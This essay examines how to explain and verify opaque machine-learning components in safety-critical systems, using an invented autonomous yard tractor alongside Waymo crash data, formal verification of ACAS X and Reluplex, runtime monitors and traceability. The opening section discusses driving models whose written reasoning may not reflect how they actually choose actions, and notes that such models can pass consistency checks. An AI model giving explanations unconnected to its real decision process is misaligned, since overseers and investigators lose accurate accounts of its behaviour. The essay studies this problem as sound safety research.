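Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. On 200 samples, an annotator compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after a stage of trial-and-error training. The later version often chose better paths even where its written reasoning had not improved or had become worse.

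They then trained a second model to check five links: from the images to the description of the scene, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the decision, from the decision to the path, and from the justification to the path. An explanation passes only if all five hold. If each held 95% of the time independently, 77% of explanations would pass. Using this checker as a training signal raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% over one established method and 18% over another, and made the first model respond 1.6 times as well to rare hazards added to the images.

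Foutter and colleagues prove that a model which acts through its reasoning will pass all five checks, but they note that a model can also pass while computing its path some other way. A consistency check can therefore show that an explanation is false, but not that it is true. For the tractor, an assessor should give more weight to a test of whether editing the explanation, or the factor it cites, changes the braking.

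### Whether anyone answers for an unexplained decision

The case for an absolute requirement rests on more than the usefulness of explanations. Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, note that policymakers and researchers consistently call for greater human accountability. From there, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

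1. Nobody should expose people to a machine that can kill them unless someone is answerable for what it does.
2. Being answerable for a decision means being able to give the reasons for it.
3. Nobody can give the reasons for a machine's decision without a faithful explanation.
4. So nobody should deploy a machine whose decisions cannot be faithfully explained.

The second premise fits an ordinary idea of accountability. Omeiza and Kunze describe accountability as a social exchange in which one side asks for an account and the other gives one and accepts responsibility if necessary. They add that driverless cars easily create gaps in responsibility, because so many parties contribute to their sensing, planning and control.

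But the premise confuses the tractor's "decision" not to slow down with the maker's decision to put the tractor in the yard. The maker can give reasons for its own decision, such as the tests it ran and the limits it set, without being able to explain the detector's output. Buiten and colleagues hold that, to assign liability, a court may not always need to understand in detail what happened. It can ask whether the producer marketed the product responsibly and tested it for its surroundings. They also reject the defence that nobody knows what happened because artificial intelligence was involved. On this view, someone is answerable for the tractor even if its decisions are opaque. The argument therefore supports requiring the maker to give reasons for its design and testing, but not to explain every decision the tractor makes.

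General reasons for trusting the tractor do not explain the particular failure that hurt the worker, as a defender of the absolute requirement can fairly point out. The worker is therefore owed an investigation, but an investigation can find the cause even if no complete explanation existed beforehand.

### Proven accuracy as a substitute

Writing about medicine in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, evidence that something works can matter more than an explanation of how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and why lithium stabilises mood was still uncertain in 2019. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London called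 it a "lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler models without assurance that they bring other benefits.

London argued that a model needs more than a good score to be trusted. Regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which testers have validated it, compare it with the alternatives in trials, and keep auditing it in use. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why the restriction matters. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Researchers took this as a reason to prefer a readable model that they could correct. London replied that the network was right about who died under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care.

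The argument applies more to some of the tractor's components than to others. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well enough to explain and justify a design. Calculating the tractor's stopping distance is like structural engineering, so an opaque method would be hard to justify. Recognising people in the rain is closer to medicine, since nobody has a theory of what a person looks like in all kinds of clothing.

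The harder problem is proving that a system is accurate. A detector can be tested on thousands of labelled images, much as a diagnostic system can, but collisions, as in the two-planner example, are much rarer. London's argument applies only when accuracy has been established, and it usually hasn't been before deployment.

Interpretability may also be valuable because it affects how people use a system. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that doctors may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that designers should take this preference seriously. Operators in the yard could have the same preference. If they begin to override the tractor because they cannot tell why it stops, the lower collision rate measured in tests will not hold in use.

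### The double standard

Human drivers cannot fully explain their decisions either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that much human choice depends on impressions and hunches below conscious belief, and that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. We still accept a few sentences of explanation from a judge or an official. The paper supports some right to explanation but objects to demands for a machine's inner workings, including the House of Lords committee's demand for a "full and satisfactory explanation".

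Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of explaining behaviour, which cite physics, the design of the parts, or beliefs and aims. We explain people's behaviour in the third way, which Dennett called the intentional stance, and Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for machines. If a human driver had hit the worker and said "I took the shape for a tarpaulin", few people would ask what had happened in the driver's brain. By this standard, "the system classified the shape as a tarpaulin" is an adequate explanation.

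A team of psychologists reached a similar view, according to the magazine The Psychologist. They concluded that it may harm society to hold accurate but inscrutable algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people whom we only imagine we understand. The magazine stresses that this holds only if the algorithm is more accurate, so the dispute again depends on proving that it is.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard of expecting more explanation for machines' decisions than for people's. One of their arguments uses the 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That description is accurate but nearly useless, because the fault was a design that relied heavily on one sensor. Engineers can inspect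 and change a machine's design far more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for it and should by default explain more.

They also argue that some networks have no beliefs that anyone could report. They imagine an image classifier that depends on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour of a pixel. This quantity has no description in ordinary language. Dennett also required that an explanation in terms of beliefs help predict behaviour. By the figures above, Alpamayo 1.5's written directions fail that test, because they gave almost no information about which side the car would end up on.

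The 737 MAX example is persuasive about what investigators need, but it supports requiring design records more than requiring readable networks. The fault was in how engineers had connected the software to its sensors, and they could have found it without inspecting any weights. For a network with no reportable beliefs, a design explanation can cover the training data and architecture without showing why the probability fell to 0.2. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations may override, so their argument supports asking more of machines but not refusing every machine that falls short.

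Another reason to ask more of the tractor than of a driver is that two hundred tractors running the same network will all make the same mistake, whereas if one driver mistakes a worker for a tarpaulin, the other drivers in the yard may not. Finding the cause of the tractor's mistake is therefore worth much more.

### What explanation adds to a safety case

Safety engineers tend to treat explanations as one kind of evidence among several. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) links each explanation method to the purpose for which somebody wants it, and describes those purposes as broadly ethical. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and Lawton, 2022) points out that a learned system often has no clear specification to check it against, and that its opacity makes the problem worse. Explanations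 might help to fill this gap.

Ward writes that explanations are useful throughout development. They can reveal gaps in the training data, inform the choice of model and help testers trace the cause of a weakness. A project's needs also depend on its tolerance for failure. A team that can learn from accidents may want explanations of past events, while a team that cannot permit an accident needs to predict what the model will do.

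Suppose heat maps from 500 test images show that the tractor's detector relies heavily on the reflective strips of safety vests. The detector may then miss workers whose vests are dirty or covered by a poncho. The maker can collect images of such workers, retrain the detector and put the new test results in the safety case. An average accuracy of 98% might have hidden the problem, because most workers in the test images wore clean vests. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) make the same point about averages in *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*.

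In this example, the engineers used the heat maps to decide where to test, and the tests supplied the evidence of safety. Even 500 faithful explanations would not show what the detector will do with the next image. The heat maps can also be somewhat unfaithful and still be useful to the safety case, because a developer misled by one loses only an afternoon. An operator who acts on a misleading message has no chance to check it first.

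### Setting the level by context

Beaudouin and colleagues propose choosing the level of explanation case by case, on a "sliding scale". The maker or regulator first considers who will receive the explanation, how much harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether users or certifiers need explanations for practical reasons. They then look at the available methods, and finally choose how much to explain about the system as a whole and about individual decisions.

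The choice's benefits to society should exceed its costs. They count seven kinds of cost: designing the explanations, losing accuracy, storing records (which may conflict with privacy), exposing trade secrets, helping people game the system, creating precedents that limit later decisions, and delaying products. For systems that can do great harm, they expect the benefits will often outweigh these costs. Their example is a driverless car's image recognition, where an explanation could help find the cause of a crash.

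These invented figures for the tractor fleet illustrate the method. Showing operators a reason for each stop costs £5,000 a year and is worth £50,000. Saving sensor data around emergency stops costs another £30,000 and is worth £80,000. Replacing the opaque planner with the readable one provides better explanations, worth £100,000, but causes three more collisions a year. The replacement is worthwhile if each collision costs £20,000, for a total of £60,000, but at £60,000 each the total is £180,000 and the maker should keep the opaque planner.

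The method can therefore require less explanation where more is at stake. More serious collisions make explanations more valuable, but they also make lost accuracy more harmful, and if the second effect is larger, the requirement for explanation weakens. A requirement graded by severity alone would become stricter. Like the compensating rule for the two planners, the method also lets good performance make up for a missing explanation, and it sets no minimum beyond what the law imposes. It also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people, since the maker saves the cost of providing an explanation while the worker with the broken ankle goes without one.

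## What verification can establish about an opaque component

Explanations can help a developer decide where to test the tractor's detector, but only verification can show that the detector is good enough. Testers can verify a component without understanding it by running it and counting its failures, and they can apply the same statistics to a neural network as to hand-written code. This is difficult for the most serious failures because they are too rare to count.

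### What a failure-free test shows

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If testers see no failures, they can rule out any rate so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05

This gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. For example, after 1,000 failure-free hours, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours.

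The hypothetical fleet of 200 tractors runs for a million hours a year. If the opaque planner causes one collision per million hours, as supposed earlier, a first year without a collision is unlikely. After one year with one collision, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 4.7 per million hours, still above the readable planner's rate of 4. After two years with two collisions, the limit would be 3.1. The maker could therefore show in about two years that the opaque planner is safer, but would have to run 200 tractors among workers during that time. If the regulator wanted the same confidence that the tractors kill at most one person per 100 million hours, the fleet would have to run for 300 years without a death.

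Aviation sets much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), note that life-critical systems have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, testers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. Butler and Finelli's example uses a stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy of such a system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

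Developers are unlikely to save much time by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed, because the remaining bugs appear more and more rarely. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as developers removed bugs. If that trend continued, a statistical model could predict when the program would be reliable enough. For six such programs, the model predicted that testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove.

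The reliability gained from redundancy is hard to establish because separately written versions of a program may not fail independently. Three teams could each write a version, with the system following the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence, citing an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, because people tend to make mistakes in the same places. At higher levels of reliability, nobody could test the assumption. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, testers who ran them for 100 years would probably never see it happen.

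The same problem would arise if the tractor had two detectors trained on the same photographs, since both might miss a worker in a rain poncho. Tests of readable code have the same statistical limits, but the maker of an opaque detector depends more on tests because engineers cannot also check the detector line by line.

Test results also apply only to conditions like those of the test. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a common problem called covariate shift, in which the system receives a different mix of inputs but the correct answer for each input stays the same. If the maker tests the detector by day and the tractor then works at night, the correct label for a worker does not change, but images that were rare in the tests become common. The 3/n limit from the daytime tests therefore does not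 apply to the failure rate at night.

### Road deaths and the largest driverless fleet

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the confidence C that testers gain from n failure-free miles is

C = 1 − Rⁿ

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers.

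Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. On its safety data site, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

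Waymo's crash counts for its own cars come from reports that US law requires, and include every crash regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of miles driven. They cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. It makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury.

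Chance cannot explain differences this large. The serious-injury figures imply about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would normally produce nine, the reduction would still be about 85%. Some of the outside evidence also favors Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years.

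Jang also found that injury comparisons need caution because driverless cars often travel empty, so a crash may injure nobody only because nobody is on board. In a comparison of crashes from 2021 to 2024, somebody was hurt in 66% of human crashes, 28% of driverless crashes, and 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger on board. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injuries per crash. They are unlikely to explain most of Waymo's lower injury rate per mile, because airbag deployments were also 82% lower and Waymo says its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

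*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a safety researcher's post to an engineering mailing list, signed Phil, objects that overall failure rates don't show how risk shifts between groups. For example, a fleet could protect its passengers while hitting more pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no sign of this, with 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. The post also mentions negligent driving, which crash rates can miss if nobody happens to get hurt.

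Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a claim about deaths, as it acknowledges, and it reports deaths only as part of broader categories. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would therefore fall just short of 95% confidence that its rate is lower, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas without much snow.

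The crash figures also do not describe any single version of the software. Waymo pools all its releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too little data for each. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is ready, and later checks that decision against the crash data. These data are strong evidence that the fleet has been much safer than the average human driver in the same places, an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. They are weaker evidence about future releases, and they were not available when Waymo had to decide whether to put the first cars on the road.

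### Proving where an advisory is safe

Tests sample the situations a system might meet, while a proof covers every situation in a stated range. The two tests of the tractor's emergency rule showed that it commands braking at a gap of 9.4 metres but not at 9.6. A proof could show that it commands braking at every gap below 9.5 metres and every speed the tractor can reach.

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues applied proof to the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They wrote equations for how two aircraft move, worked out the positions from which each advisory would keep them apart, and used theorem-proving software to check the result. They could then compare these safe regions with the system's table of expected costs without trying to explain its entries.

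A simplified calculation shows what a safe region is. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will meet in t seconds. One receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and its pilot takes five seconds to react. To avoid a near mid-air collision, the aircraft must be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they meet:

25 × (t − 5) ≥ 100, so t ≥ 9

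The climb advisory is safe if it comes at least nine seconds before the aircraft pass each other. If the table first advised this climb at seven seconds, the aircraft would pass only 50 feet apart, so that entry would be outside the safe region.

Jeannin and colleagues found entries of this kind in the then-current version of ACAS X. Such an entry is not always a mistake, since the system might strengthen its advice a second later, or no safe advice might be left to give. But the findings give engineers a specific list of cases to examine that random simulation might never have reached.

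The proof depends on the equations and assumes that the other aircraft will not change its vertical speed and that the pilot will follow the advice, which one of the crews at Überlingen did not do. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* later extended the method to encounters in which the other aircraft also manoeuvres. Leahy and colleagues note that engineers often cannot verify a complex system itself and have to verify a model of it. A correct proof of this kind gives certainty about the model, but people still have to judge whether the model matches the world.

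### Proving properties of a neural network

Engineers can also prove things about a neural network without understanding why it works. Most networks of the kind that researchers have verified contain neurons that output max(0, x). Each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a network with a single such neuron:

y = 2 × max(0, x − 3) + 1

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 5 when x is between 0 and 5. If x is at most 3, the neuron outputs zero and y is 1. If x is above 3, then y = 2x − 5, which is at most 5. These two cases cover every input in the range, so the requirement holds even for inputs that nobody has tried.

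Each neuron has two possible cases, so 300 neurons can have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) reduced the work with a method called Reluplex. It treats the network and the requirement as one set of constraints and searches for an input that would break the requirement. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, and can often rule out huge numbers of combinations together. If the search finishes without finding an input that breaks the requirement, none exists.

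"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests on 45 networks trained to replace the large lookup table of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. The method proved, for instance, that one network always advises a strong right turn if an intruder is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. For another network, it found an input that broke a requirement, which gave the developers an exact case to correct. The proofs did not make the networks interpretable, so they are evidence against the view that engineers must be able to interpret a component before they can verify it.

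The method becomes much harder to use as networks grow. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), methods that calculate cautious bounds could then handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while the networks in real systems had millions. Cautious bounds can show that a network meets a requirement, but a network may meet the requirement even when the bounds fail to show it. Some methods can handle larger networks, but only if no more than a few of the inputs may change.

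Most of this work concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to one input do not change the answer. For the tractor, engineers might prove that the detector still reports a worker in one photograph if the brightness of each pixel changes by up to 1%. This proof would rule out some failures from camera noise, but it would not show that the detector recognises the same worker crouching, or a different worker in the next photograph.

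### Why "recognise every person" resists proof

The tractor's maker would most like to prove that the detector reports a person whenever one is in the image. To prove this, engineers would have to define the set of all images that contain a person. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can write "closer than this distance" as an inequality. Nobody can write a similar formula that specifies which patterns of pixels show a person. A complete formula would be a perfect detector, and the maker could install it in the tractor instead of the network.

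Some specification languages can obscure the possibility that perception is wrong. Bensalem and colleagues describe one set of requirements for an unmanned aircraft that includes conditions such as "horizontal intruder distance > 250". Engineers can reason precisely about such a condition, but only by assuming that the perception system reports the distance correctly. Another language has a condition for "x is a pedestrian" that refers to what x actually is, which allows for perception to be wrong. This language can express the right requirement, but engineers still have no way to calculate from the pixels whether x is a pedestrian.

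Leahy and colleagues use the example rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To verify it, engineers need separate descriptions of how the system identifies a pedestrian from sensor signals, how it decides to stop, and how the brakes carry out that decision. They may be able to verify each part separately, but combining the results into one claim about the vehicle is difficult.

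Hawkins and colleagues show in their AMLAS guidance how far engineers can narrow the gap. They first require the vehicle's detector to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the vehicle is 50 metres away. For the network, this becomes a requirement that no rectangle it draws around a pedestrian be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would contain the whole person. Testers can measure this on any image in which someone has marked the pedestrians. But they cannot prove it for unmarked images, and the people doing the marking may disagree about a dim shape beside a trailer.

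Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a guarantee that a learned component will never fail is infeasible in practice. They propose a statistical guarantee instead:

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate and 1 − δ is the confidence that the true rate is no higher. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, the 3/n rule requires 3,000 test images with no errors. A developer who expects some errors needs more images. A standard inequality requires about 15,000 to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the observed one. Both figures hold only if the images are an independent and representative sample of what the tractor will meet, and 15,000 frames from one afternoon's video would not meet that condition.

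A collection of this size is practical to gather, so statistical evidence is much more useful for a detector than for a whole vehicle. But an error rate of one in a thousand images does not establish a low rate of deaths. The maker has to show separately how often missing a person would lead to a collision, and whether the detector would recover in the next image or keep missing the same person.

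### Verifying a monitor strictly

If engineers cannot verify the opaque component to the required level, they may be able to add a runtime monitor that they can verify. A runtime monitor, such as the tractor's emergency brake, is a simpler component that watches a complex one and overrides it when the system is about to break a safety limit.

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues advise that a learned component may need to meet less demanding safety requirements if components without machine learning provide redundancy. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for such a safety case, with three kinds of guard around the learned component. On the tractor, an environmental guard might check that the rain is still light enough, a health guard that the lidar is working, and a behaviour guard that the planned path keeps a safe distance from obstacles. The template also lists "defeaters",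 which are reasons to doubt a claim, and the maker has to answer them.

One reason for doubt is that the monitor and the network may fail together. Suppose the detector misses one person in 100 and the emergency brake's lidar misses one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both will miss the same person once in 100,000 cases. But if one in ten of the detector's misses happens in heavy spray that also blinds the lidar, both will miss the same person about once in 1,000 cases, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant programs applies here too. A separate lidar and separate code make joint failures less likely, but the maker cannot calculate the joint failure rate by multiplying the two individual rates.

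A monitor can also work perfectly and still fail to prevent an injury. In the invented accident, the worker stepped out half a metre inside the tractor's stopping distance, and nobody would have found a fault in the brake's code. The maker could add a stricter rule limiting the tractor to 2 metres per second near any parked trailer. With the same reaction time and braking, it would stop in 1.8 metres, whether or not the detector recognised the worker. The maker could verify this rule completely, but the tractor would have to drive slowly past every trailer in the yard.

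A system that overrides the network must then choose another action. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but cannot by itself decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid difficult conditions or stop. Stopping is usually safe for a yard tractor, but a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Engineers therefore have to specify and verify the fallback as well as the monitor.

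Some monitors are designed to detect when the network is unreliable. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a road-sign detector might fail. The sign may be outside the operational design domain, as a Chinese sign would be for a car developed for Europe. It may be a rare European sign that is inside the domain but has too few examples in the training images. Or the network may have failed to learn the sign despite having enough examples. A monitor that checks the car's location could easily catch the first kind of failure but could not detect the other two.

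Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that compares each new input with the network's past decisions. It groups similar decisions and encloses each group in a box, using the network's internal features as coordinates. The system accepts the network's answer if a new image falls into a box representing good past behaviour, and rejects it if the box represents bad behaviour. The strength of any claim about a box depends on how many examples it contains. With 50 examples and no errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 6% on the error rate inside that box, which is far too high for finding people. Bensalem and colleagues had not yet worked out how to combine the limits for individual boxes into one guarantee for the whole system.

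A monitor that rejected every input would make any network safe but useless. Strict verification of a monitor therefore also requires a limit on how often the monitor may intervene.

### A provably safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that a monitor can apply to a driverless car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). One rule sets the smallest gap at which a car can follow another without hitting it in a specified worst case, where the car in front brakes as hard as possible and the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes only gently.

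The minimum gap is the distance the rear car travels before it stops, minus the distance the front car travels:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

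Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The reaction time is 0.5 s, the acceleration 2 m/s², the minimum braking 4 m/s² and the maximum braking 8 m/s².

- During the reaction time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres.

The minimum gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The tractor's emergency rule is a special case of the same formula. If the obstacle is stationary and the tractor does not accelerate, the formula gives 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 metres, and the rule adds a two-metre margin.

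If all the assumptions hold, a car that obeys this rule cannot hit the one in front, whatever network plans its route. Developers could replace the network without having to prove the rule again. However, the formula takes the gap and the two speeds from the car's sensors. Suppose the front car is travelling at 10 m/s but the perception system reports 20. The true minimum gap is then 59 metres, but the monitor will accept 40. If the perception system misses the front car, the monitor cannot calculate a minimum gap. A monitor that relies on the same learned detector as the planner is therefore affected by the detector's mistakes, even if engineers have verified the formula.

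The rule also causes needless interventions. A gap of 40 metres at this speed is about two seconds of driving, and in dense traffic people often follow more closely. If another car moved into the gap, the monitor would have to slow its own car although nobody was in real danger. Engineers can reduce the gap by changing the assumptions. If they assume the front car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², the same formula gives 15 metres. The proof would still be correct but would no longer cover a front car that brakes harder. Someone has to decide how unlikely an event must be before the rule may ignore it, because that threshold cannot be derived mathematically.

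### Grading the evidence

A regulator who required proof that an opaque detector never misses a person would in effect ban such detectors. Bensalem and colleagues describe the underlying disagreement as between two views of safety. On the "binary" view, engineers should find the exact boundary within which a system is safe and keep the system inside it. On the "probabilistic" view, which they favour for systems with AI, the boundary is too blurred for that, and engineers should measure how likely each outcome is. Different parts of a machine can be treated differently. The binary view suits the tractor's emergency brake, since engineers can state its boundary in metres, but it does not suit the detector.

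AMLAS sets out a process for components that nobody can prove correct. Its six stages cover the component's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers add evidence to the safety case, and they return to an earlier stage if the results are not good enough. If the detector missed too many crouching workers, for example, they might collect more images, retrain it or reconsider the requirement. Hodge and colleagues add that the people who verify the network should be independent of its developers, who should not have access to the test data.

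The process needs a threshold for "good enough", which Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking from the performance of an existing system, an accepted standard or the views of people who know the setting well. For a cancer-screening network, they would set the required rates of correct and false alarms based on how well human experts do and how closely a doctor checks the results. The tractor's maker could start from how often human drivers in the yard fail to notice a worker, then set a stricter limit because no driver is on board. This is a graded requirement, but once the engineers have set the threshold, the detector must meet it in full.

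Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more general scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They divide a safety guarantee into three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. They rank verifiers from those that give no quantitative guarantee to those that produce a formal proof. A regulator could use this ranking as a graded requirement by demanding a higher-ranked verifier for more dangerous systems.

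A verifier's rung on the ladder would be a poor measure of safety on its own, because a verifier can be no better than the model and specification it uses. The tractor's maker could formally prove that the planner never hits anyone in a model where the detector finds every person. That proof would put the verifier at the top of the ladder but leave out the most likely cause of an accident, which is the detector missing someone. A statistical test of the real detector would rank lower but reveal much more. A regulator who used the ladder would therefore also have to set requirements for the model and the specification.

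Another option is to add vehicles as the evidence grows. Leahy and colleagues discuss a requirement of less than one accident per million hours, and object that collecting enough data would mean running unverified systems for a long time. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations that change as the technology develops. The tractor's maker might begin with ten tractors, which would run for a total of 50,000 hours a year. A year without a collision would show only that the rate is below 60 per million hours. That bound is too weak to tell the two planners apart, but the year of operation would probably reveal a gross fault while exposing far fewer workers than a full fleet would. The regulator could then allow 50 tractors, and later 200. A major change to the detector would weaken the case for counting the earlier hours, so the maker would have to choose between improving the software and keeping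 its evidence.

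## Traceability in development and after an accident

When the tractor's maker changes the detector, it has to find out which requirements, tests and parts of the safety case the change affects. Trace links help engineers do this, and there is good evidence that they are worth the effort for ordinary code. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) includes a report by Patrick Mäder on an experiment in which 71 people did programming tasks on existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With the links, people worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. But those links led to code that a programmer could read and edit.

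### Where a trace link should end

In the same collection, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán ask how engineers should trace a requirement, such as stopping for crossing pedestrians, when a neural network implements it. They list three things engineers could link the requirement to: a "safety cage" around the network, a human-interpretable model of the network, or the examples used to train and test it. They propose these as research topics and do not work out what an auditor would check.

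The tractor's safety cage is its emergency brake. An auditor can follow the link to a few lines of code, repeat the tests at 9.4 and 9.6 metres, and confirm that the brake does not get its distances from the learned detector. However, the brake reacts only to what is already in the path, so the auditor also has to identify whom it leaves unprotected, such as anyone who steps out inside the stopping distance, as the worker in the invented accident did. The maker must either slow the tractor near trailers or trace the rest of the requirement to something else.

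If the link ends in a readable model of the detector, the auditor can read the model's rules. One rule might require an upright outline, which would suggest that the detector may miss crouching workers. But the tractor runs the network rather than the readable model, so the auditor also has to check that the two agree. Suppose they agree on 9,900 of 10,000 test images, but 60 of the 100 disagreements are among the 200 images of crouching workers. The readable model is then wrong about the detector in 30% of those 200 images. To discover this, the auditor needs labelled images of crouching workers, and the maker could use those to test the detector directly. Ending the link in a readable model works better if the model is part of the vehicle and controls it, as the concept layer in CW-Net does.

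If the requirement is linked to training examples, the auditor can count how many cover each combination of conditions. Five poses, six kinds of clothing and four kinds of light make 120 combinations, and a set of 20,000 images might still have none of a crouching worker in a poncho at dusk. The auditor can also check a random sample of labels. If 300 labels contain no mistakes, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. These checks don't show that the network learned what the developers intended, so the requirement also needs a link to results on images kept out of training.

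*Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019) adds more possible end points, including the code that calls the network, its architecture and its weights, and suggests that a safety case may need several of them. Linking a requirement to individual weights is impractical, but the whole file of weights is easy to link. The maker can store a digital fingerprint of the file with the test results, so that an auditor can confirm that the network on the tractor is the one that passed. For the tractor, it would be most useful to link the requirement on obstacles in the path to the cage, and the requirement on recognising people to the data, the test results and the fingerprinted file.

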